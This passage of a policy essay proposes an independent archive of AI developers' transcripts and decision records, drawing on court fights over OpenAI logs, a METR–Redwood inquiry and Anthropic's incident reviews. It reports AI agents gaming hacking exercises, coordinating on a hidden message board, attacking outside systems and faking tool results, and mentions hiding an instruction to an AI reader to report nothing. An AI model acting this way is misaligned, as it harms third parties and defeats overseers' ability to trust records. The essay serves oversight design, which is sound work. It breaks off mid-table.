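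Enclaves can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves using physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000. AVERI's test used an Intel enclave. An archive's enclave should therefore run in a building that the developer doesn't control, and someone other than the developer or the chipmaker's largest customer should check the attestation.

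An AI system inside the enclave could answer questions that a simple search can't, such as whether anyone asked for a model that favours a particular person. But a questioner who can't see the text would struggle to check the answer. Even an accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. If it read 100 million sessions a week and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a week.

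An attacker who expected the AI reader to see a transcript could also hide an instruction in it to report nothing unusual. The archive could use two readers, neither from the developer under investigation, and plant fake abuses to test whether the readers find them. The readers could also return the reference numbers of suspicious records, so that the panel could ask the keyholders to open a few and check.

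### When a court demands the records

Courts can force a company to preserve records it would normally delete and to hand over records it would prefer to keep secret. The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI has tested both powers on an unusually large set of AI logs. Those logs are customers' conversations with ChatGPT, but an archive of internal transcripts could face similar demands.

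The Times and other publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

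OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, called the demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to its users. Lightcap said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

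OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the publishers that the court approved in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already preserved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed.

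The parties then argued about how many logs OpenAI should hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected to need about 12 weeks to prepare the smaller set and 36 for the larger, because it had to retrieve the data from an offline system and process it manually. The publishers accepted 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search those logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

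Wang rejected that plan, and Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. Lee explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) that the other conversations were relevant too, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites. Stein thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected users well enough. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

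The rejected plan shows the risk of letting the company under investigation run approved questions itself. The company decides what counts as a match, and nobody else sees what it left out. An archive should have someone else run the approved questions.

The publishers also claim that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them on 24 occasions after the lawsuit began, according to MediaPost. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", a lawyer for several of the newspapers said in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request yet. Whoever is right, a custody contract should require the developer to deliver records in a searchable format.

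Records that reach a court may also become public. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep most of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. The shooter had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the province of British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Corley rejected OpenAI's arguments about a police investigation, a US law on stored communications, and Canadian privacy. She let the company withhold only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name.

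### What California's lawsuit may reach

State governments are trying to obtain the kind of internal records an archive would hold. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its safety and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. Bonta's office had already served an investigative subpoena and says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

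If the case proceeds, each side can demand relevant records from the other. To show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, California has to compare them with what OpenAI's staff knew, so it will probably ask for agents' transcripts, monitoring alerts, approvals of the test environment, and any warnings from employees. OpenAI can object that a request is too broad or covers legal advice, and a judge would decide.

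The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gives an idea of how much a state may ask for. It demands that OpenAI hand over all documents about the July break-in, including drafts, and any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves. OpenAI must also name every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing. If it no longer has a document, it must say who destroyed it, when and why.

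Such a demand could also cover records held by an outside archive. Alabama asks for everything in OpenAI's "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is. If a developer can recall its records from the archive, a court may decide that the developer still controls them. The state could also subpoena the archive directly. Lind's name, which the public summary leaves out, might then go to a state government. The archive should obey valid orders, but it should first notify the developer where the law allows. It should also first ask the judge to narrow the request and protect the names of objectors.

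The records may matter more than the fines. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count many more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices, which could in principle include better record-keeping.

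### Will legal risk lead companies to keep fewer records?

A developer's lawyers will probably object that an opponent can use any record in court. Recent cases support them. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. In September 2026 the court unsealed internal messages in which the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive, period", meaning they replace publishers' work. A privacy expert quoted in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* thinks this could destroy OpenAI's main defence, though other lawyers disagree. Executives who read about these cases may well write less down.

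A company can also avoid a preservation order by never creating the record. Some of OpenAI's business customers have agreements under which it doesn't log their prompts or the model's answers. Lightcap told them that the 2025 order didn't affect them, because there was nothing to preserve. These agreements protect customers' privacy, but a developer could also choose not to log its own executives' prompts and the model's answers to them.

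The objection is weaker for logs of AI agents, because developers need them. OpenAI relied on stored reasoning to work out how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, and without logs it would have had little to tell its customers, insurers or the police. Having no records is also risky in court. Under US federal rules, if a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence it had a duty to preserve, a judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

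Logs can also help a defendant. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the penalties the publishers want could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI is fighting to keep that option, even though it resisted handing over the full sample. A decision record could similarly protect Webb if it showed that she considered Lind's warning carefully and had a good reason to go ahead.

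The risk is therefore greatest for candid messages and decision records, which a company can operate without, at least for a while. A voluntary archive would increase the risk by giving the company's opponents a second place to look. A private contract can't prevent that, because it doesn't bind people who haven't signed it.

A law could help by protecting some of the records. Since 2005, US hospitals have been able to send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's later review of what went wrong, while leaving the warning, the decision and the transcripts available to courts. Protecting those original records too would encourage companies to write more down, but it would also let executives keep evidence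 against them out of court.

The law would also have to require developers to create the original records. Otherwise, a developer could accept the protection for its reviews and still settle the important questions by phone, without leaving a written record.

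## Investigating with the records

An investigator who has permission to open the records still has to get reliable answers from them. The fullest attempt so far was in August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face a month earlier. No outsider held a copy of the records, so the investigators depended on what OpenAI gave them. Their difficulties are a fair guide to which problems an archive would solve.

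### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and it made up about 95% of the agents in the attack.

Many of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but those that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, within four hours the agents had a method of cheating on any exercise. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look honest, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

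Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the incident with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercises had encouraged the misconduct. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice.

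| Visit | Transcripts available | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | The full message board arrived late on the last day, and the investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | They began tracing messages to the agents that wrote them, and found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | They could follow the agents' joint projects, and discovered that some agents had faked parts of their transcripts |

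The extra material corrected some basic misunderstandings. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project stage, when it was actually the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers.

OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They did not examine the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had encrypted it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

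### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published a separate report on the same day, August 26, covering a much longer period. It dates the first file that agents left on the server to April 20 and the first message to May 12. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

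A week later the server failed. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage, blocked the weakness it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents set up a new message board the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. METR's agreement did not cover this, so the public has only the company's account of who knew what in June.

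The two reports also seem to disagree about whether agents falsified their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a tool appear to return something it had not, though these fakes were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if OpenAI means that no agent rewrote a stored log, because a log can accurately record a faked result. METR found no successful rewriting either. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report explains the difference. Someone with the original logs could probably settle the question quickly.

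Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents and the examples of their messages its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. But METR's report describes the instructions in general terms and quotes many messages from July.

### How independent the inquiry was

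OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled the paraphrases. When OpenAI cut something else, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing.

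Critics online thought the inquiry was too small and narrow. One said that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could delete parts of it. Another argued that the investigators should have pulled out, or at least protested publicly, once they saw that the trouble had begun before the period they were allowed to study. METR accurately stated in its report that root causes were outside its scope, but the critics were objecting to that limit.

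If the investigators had pulled out, the public would not have learned most of what it now knows. As Platformer notes, OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, and it let the investigators in voluntarily. They also got more data by staying. On August 3 they asked OpenAI for broader data, and it declined because collecting it would take too long. They asked again on August 13, after showing how much was missing, and OpenAI agreed to most of the request the next day. The critics are still right about the terms, because if OpenAI had refused again, the investigators could only have published a weaker report.

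METR had negotiated better terms in some respects for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. For that report, METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face inquiry |
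|---|---|---|
| Models | Each company's most capable internal models, with their full reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the attack |
| Other information | Private details of how each company used and monitored AI | Transcripts, the message board and conversations with researchers |
| Approval | No company could veto the report, but each controlled its own non-public information | OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information |
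| Withdrawal | A company could leave without the public knowing, until it approved the release of its information | Voluntary, but OpenAI had publicly announced the review |

The right to leave silently is the most worrying of these terms. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking what it could publish. A company could therefore have read an unflattering report and dropped out, and readers would never have known it took part. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to the assessment.

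With an archive, a developer that left an inquiry could not take its records with it.

### Anthropic searches its own transcripts

A developer that investigates itself has none of these access problems, but it can still miss incidents. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began to check whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that, within a day, found three break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the break-ins.

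Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and found a batch that its AI-run search had missed. The incident took place in January. The model had made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. It then broke into a stranger's system, apparently believing that this was part of the test.

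Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It said it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

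METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement with Anthropic that initially lasts eight weeks, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's.

In late July METR said such inquiries need more than transcripts, interviews and use of the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar incidents happened during training. For the most thorough inquiries, it also wants ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take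 weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

An archive of transcripts and decision records would supply only some of this. How much it would help depends on the stage of the inquiry.

### Preserving the evidence

Stopping an incident can destroy the evidence of it. On July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down software that the agents had started, disabled the parts of the server used for messages, and deleted administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also began rebuilding the affected systems. The responders could hardly have waited for an investigator, because the agents held administrator rights inside the company.

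The agents' working environments occasionally reset, which wiped the latest part of the transcript. METR estimates that it lost 3–4% of the relevant activity this way. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that they could test the method.

Most of this would have survived if OpenAI had sent a record holder a copy of each step as it happened. The copy would have had reliable times, and an agent with administrator rights at OpenAI could not have edited it. It would also have contained most of the message board, even though nobody would have thought to list a folder on a software server as a channel to copy. Agents posted their messages by giving commands, and those commands are in their transcripts.

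The outside copy would have contained the faked results too, unless the recorder captured what the tools really did. The agents faked these results because they wrongly thought the scorer would read their transcripts, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive people. But a model that knows about an archive and cares what the archive's readers conclude would have a similar reason to falsify its records, so the people who run the archive should assume that some models will try.

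### Establishing completeness

The investigators checked their transcripts against the message board to estimate how much was missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for transcripts from the agents that had written them. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

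OpenAI may not have been hiding anything. It had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems, which proved a poor way to find everyone involved. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the main period that mentioned the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author, but could not trace the remaining one.

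That is a strong result. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain one or none of theirs only about 4% of the time:

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.037

But the test doesn't cover agents that never posted on the board. METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though it believes this was only a small share of the traffic.

With a complete outside copy, the investigators could have run the simpler search on the first day instead of two and a half weeks later. They would still have needed the message board, or some other independent list, to check whether the copy was complete. The panel that approves an opening should also learn from OpenAI's first attempt and define the scope by a plain rule, such as every session from the same test in the same two weeks. A list of suspicious words will miss people and agents that nobody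 suspects yet.

### Searching

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 30 years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing and eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. They ran 12 searches across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading security checks. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six had considered it.

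The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to check, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the action.

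GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they said it might have done so without their noticing. An early search for deception missed the faked tool results, and the later search for tampering missed a case involving the agent that had founded the message board, so the true share of transcripts with faked results is probably higher than 7%.

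An archive would give investigators more time and a wider choice of tools. They could have several companies' models read the same transcripts and compare the answers, and they could go back to check a doubtful account. METR added a few episodes to its report after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not return to the transcripts to confirm them. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing, but the $400,000 is about 2% of the yearly budget estimated earlier for an archive serving five developers. The record holder could therefore afford an occasional search of this size without asking the developer under investigation for free credits.

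An outside party that holds the logs can still miss relevant records when it searches them. Anthropic had all its own transcripts and still overlooked a batch. Investigators should test their search with planted examples, as an archive would test its AI readers, and publish how many of them the search finds.

### Interviewing staff

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. They also heard possible explanations that were not in the data. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why agents followed instructions from strangers on the board. The investigators could not pursue this because training was outside the investigation's scope.

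Interviews matter even more for decisions made by people. The agents' transcripts would not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. A decision record could have shown who gave that advice, what they had seen, and whether anyone objected. METR worked mainly from the message board and the agents' transcripts, so it had no such record.

An archive might not have had it either. Letting a test continue does not feel like a decision that needs an entry, and the staff may have agreed to this in a short call. A developer could fix this by requiring an entry whenever someone closes a serious security alarm without stopping the activity that triggered it.

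Investigators who already have the records can ask more specific questions, which are harder to answer vaguely. For example, they can ask an engineer about a message the engineer sent at 4 p.m. on June 27 instead of asking what people knew in June. But having the records doesn't let them force anyone to talk. Employees need the developer's permission to share confidential information, as in Anthropic's agreement with METR, and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for sharing it.

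### Reproducing the behaviour

A transcript records only one run, and the model might act differently in another. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means restarting a model from some point in the transcript and seeing what it does, sometimes after editing the evidence it was given.

The results changed how Anthropic saw its incidents. Its internal research model had stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real, which looked encouraging in July. But when Anthropic restarted the model from the same part of the run, it usually kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that this was false, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for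 two newer models.

Nobody could have learned this by reading the original transcripts more carefully. At OpenAI, METR could not run such tests on the main model, which was a much bigger limitation than a few missing transcripts.

In one preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that the tools and instructions from its commercial products made models more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the exercises. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check either claim without the models, the monitoring software and the original test environment.

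An archive that held only logs would not have helped here. Depositing copies of the models as well, as Davidson proposes, would help only if investigators could run them. Running them would take specialised chips, a secure building, a working copy of the test environment, and either the developer's consent or a legal order. The custody contract should therefore specify who may run a deposited model after a serious incident, and where. Investigators could also search an archived copy of the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour, but an ablation test requires retraining a model, which only the developer or somebody with similar resources can do.

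### Reporting the findings

Between August 1 and August 24, the investigators and OpenAI exchanged several drafts, which caught some errors but also gave the company repeated chances to influence the wording. METR used a better process for the Frontier Risk Report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor changes for accuracy.

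Holding the records does not give anyone the right to publish them, so the contract has to grant that right separately. But an archive would let a second investigator check the published report against the same evidence and say whether the redactions hid anything important. At present, readers have to rely on the original investigators' statement that they did not.

The investigators should report what they asked for and did not get, how they or the developer selected the data, and how much they think is missing. METR did most of this, which made its report more useful. The investigators should also leave their search instructions and results in the archive so that others can repeat the work with better tools.

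The first report may well be wrong about something important. Anthropic took six weeks to revise its diagnosis, and METR substantially rewrote its report after each return visit. The 60-day limit suggested earlier on permission to read the records would have covered METR's work at OpenAI but might be too short for a full investigation of causes. The panel should be able to renew the permission, and the record holder should keep the evidence for much longer.

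## Preventing the record holder from gaining hidden power

Over time, a record holder accumulates information that people would prefer it didn't have. After ten years, an archive serving five developers would contain records of mistakes by hundreds of executives, some of whom might by then hold public office, as well as many of the industry's technical secrets. The holder could gain influence from these files without altering or losing any of them.

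### How custody turns into power

The crudest method is to threaten disclosure. Suppose Carol Webb has become chief executive, and the head of the archive remarks over lunch that her entry of 12 March is still on file. The head has asked for nothing, but Webb now has a reason to support the archive's next budget. The best defence is to split the key so that the head can't read the entry alone. The drawback is that nobody will notice an abuse recorded in a sealed file until something else arouses suspicion.

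Leaking part of a record can do as much harm as a threat. An insider could give a journalist Jonas Lind's warning without Webb's answer to it, a week before a government decides on a contract. The archive can make leaking riskier by giving every reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked page identifies the reader who had it. Webb should also have the right to publish the rest of the entry. But marked copies would expose an honest employee who leaks because the archive is hiding evidence. Staff therefore need an outside body where they can safely report this.

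Deliberate silence is harder to catch because it has no obvious victim. A reader might find that a developer has exempted its chief executive from monitoring, say nothing, and later get a well-paid job there. Rosenbacke and colleagues want their proposed supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. In an archive, readers could write a dated note whenever they look into something suspicious and decide not to pursue it. A corrupt reader wouldn't write the note, so a second reader from another organisation should check a sample of the same records, though this would expose the developer's secrets to more people.

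Staff could also make money from what they read. Somebody who learned that a large training run had failed could sell shares in the chip supplier before the news came out. The simplest rule would forbid staff to own shares in AI developers, chipmakers or cloud providers, except through broad investment funds. This would make recruitment harder, because many people who can interpret these records have worked for a developer and still own shares in it that they may be unable to sell quickly.

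A record holder that serves several developers can compare them, which no developer can do for itself. METR could temporarily make such comparisons while preparing its Frontier Risk Report, and there is no sign that it misused what it saw. But a holder with permanent files it could read could tell a favoured company how far behind its rivals were, or tell one government which company to pressure. Having a separate team for each developer would prevent this, and a panel could still look for abuses common to several companies by asking every team the same approved question.

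New uses of the archive are probably the most likely way for the record holder to gain power, since each one can seem reasonable. A government might ask the record holder to search the archive for foreign spies, then for staff who leak secrets, and then for staff who talk to journalists. The custody contract should state the archive's purpose and require the developer, the panel and a representative of the developer's staff all to agree to any change to that purpose. This rule would also delay uses that nearly everybody would support, such as searching for evidence of an imminent attack.

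### Attacks on METR

A thief who copied the archive would gain many of these powers without having to follow any of the rules. METR (2026) describes two incidents that year which show that organisations holding developers' information are already targets.

In March, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI system had written the application, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. Attackers found the server, and METR suspects they did so by searching lists of new websites, such as the Certificate Transparency logs that help expose false certificates. They asked one of the agents for its key to an AI company's public models, and the agent gave it to them.

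Over three weeks, the attackers used the key to use about $600,000 worth of computing. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. The AI company had also provided the computing for free, so METR didn't receive a large bill that could have alerted it.

In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and possibly access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. At about the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a flaw that let outsiders query unpublished data. The database was supposed to contain only material from public models, but some output from sensitive ones had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same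 page, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or saw any private data.

METR responded to the warning by taking nearly all its public services offline. It put the faulty page back online a few days later without noticing the flaw. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a head of security.

We can't infer from two incidents at one organisation how often such attacks succeed. But these attackers appear to have been ordinary criminals, and METR holds much less than a full archive would. A foreign intelligence service would be more patient and better at hiding. The misfiled data is the most useful warning for an archive. If staff seal only the files marked as sensitive, they will eventually leave a sensitive one open, so the archive should seal everything on arrival. The drawback is that staff will then need permission even for harmless work,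 such as checking whether a file is readable.

### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972. The fullest official account of how the FBI used its files in politics is *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, part of a 1976 report by the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the US intelligence agencies.

White House officials often asked the FBI for a "name check", a search of its existing files on a person. The committee considered these checks especially harmful because nobody did new work to verify allegations that had sat in the files for years. A former FBI official testified that the agency sent the White House everything it had.

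Shortly before the 1964 election, an aide to President Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI for checks on everybody in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent. In 1967, after seven senators had criticised the bombing of North Vietnam, the White House requested and received a memo on what the FBI had on file about each of them. Under President Richard Nixon, the White House asked the FBI about the television reporter Daniel Schorr. The FBI misunderstood and began a full background investigation, with interviews that made the inquiry public. Officials then pretended they were considering Schorr for a job.

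The FBI also volunteered information, sometimes apparently to win favour. The committee concluded that this strengthened the agency's position whichever party was in power. Members of Congress believed, correctly, that the FBI had damaging material on politicians. House Majority Leader Hale Boggs said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could restrict politicians as effectively as surveillance itself.

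Boggs's remark implies that the holder of a sealed archive will have some of Hoover's power if politicians and executives believe it can read their files, even if it can't. The holder should therefore publish how the sealing works and let outsiders test it.

Unlike the FBI, which could tap telephones and follow people, a record holder only receives what a developer sends. But the messages of several thousand employees would still contain plenty of embarrassing material, which is another reason to exclude personnel and medical matters.

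The committee could describe these abuses partly because the FBI had written them down. In 1967, Johnson's aide Marvin Watson asked the FBI for information on officials who had helped investigate a former Johnson aide. Watson said the president wanted no record of the request, but Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's contact with the White House, recorded it anyway. Watson later asked the FBI to address its replies to a more junior staff member so that nobody reading them would suspect the president's interest. An archive's access log should therefore name the person who wants the information as well as the person who submits the request.

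Thomas Bishop, the former official who described the name checks, also said that a law against them "wouldn't have made a bit of difference" if the president had asked. This is good evidence against relying on a written purpose clause alone, because staff will find it hard to refuse somebody who controls their careers, even when the contract forbids the request.

Hoover kept some "Official and Confidential" files in his own office. In 1975, FBI inspectors had to question staff to find out what had happened to the files from that office, according to documents published by the Church Committee. His secretary, Helen Gandy, told Congress that she had destroyed his personal files after his death and that they had contained only private correspondence. Nobody could check this because the files were gone. To prevent anyone from keeping a private collection, an archive needs a complete index that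 its head can't alter, with a copy stored elsewhere.

### The ten-year term

Congress responded to Hoover's long tenure by limiting how long an FBI director could serve. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ten-Year Term for FBI Director* (1974) gave two aims: to protect directors from improper pressure by their superiors, and to stop them from becoming too independent. The committee worried that a director who served for long might gain so much power that no president could remove them.

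The committee rejected a four-year term for the FBI director because a director who wanted another one might try to please the president. A ten-year term would outlast any president who served two full terms. The committee was less sure about reappointment. Having to face the Senate again might restrain a director, but it might also lead the director to seek favour late in the first term. The committee's bill allowed a second term. According to a later Senate report, the bill's sponsor, Robert Byrd, eventually decided that ten years was enough. The law Congress passed in 1976 allows only one term, and the FBI describes it as a reaction to J. Edgar Hoover's 48 years in charge.

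Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) says that Congress saw the ten-year term as both a maximum and a minimum. The maximum has held fairly well, though Congress gave Robert Mueller two more years in 2011.

The law does much less to protect an FBI director from early dismissal than to limit how long one can serve. It puts no conditions on the president's power to dismiss a director, as the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* notes. The 1974 committee hoped that presidents would hesitate because the Senate could refuse to confirm a replacement. But in 2017, President Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into the job, and the Senate confirmed a successor within three months.

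An archive's head should also serve a single term that only proven misconduct can end early. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, points to the Federal Reserve as a model. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president needs a good reason to remove one, and the Fed has its own income. Caputo acknowledges that such protections slow decisions, and that US courts have become less willing to let Congress limit the president's control over agencies. A private foundation should avoid that legal problem, since its head wouldn't be a government official, but a bad head would be hard to remove for a decade.

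### The database of every US stock trade

In May 2010, US share prices collapsed, briefly wiping out nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within minutes. Regulators had to piece together what happened from records that exchanges kept in different forms. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order from when a broker receives it until it is completed or cancelled. In 2024, it recorded 154 trillion events.

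This is the closest large example of an industry continuously sending records of its internal activity to a central record holder. Disputes over it have been about money, privacy and control.

| | Estimate in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
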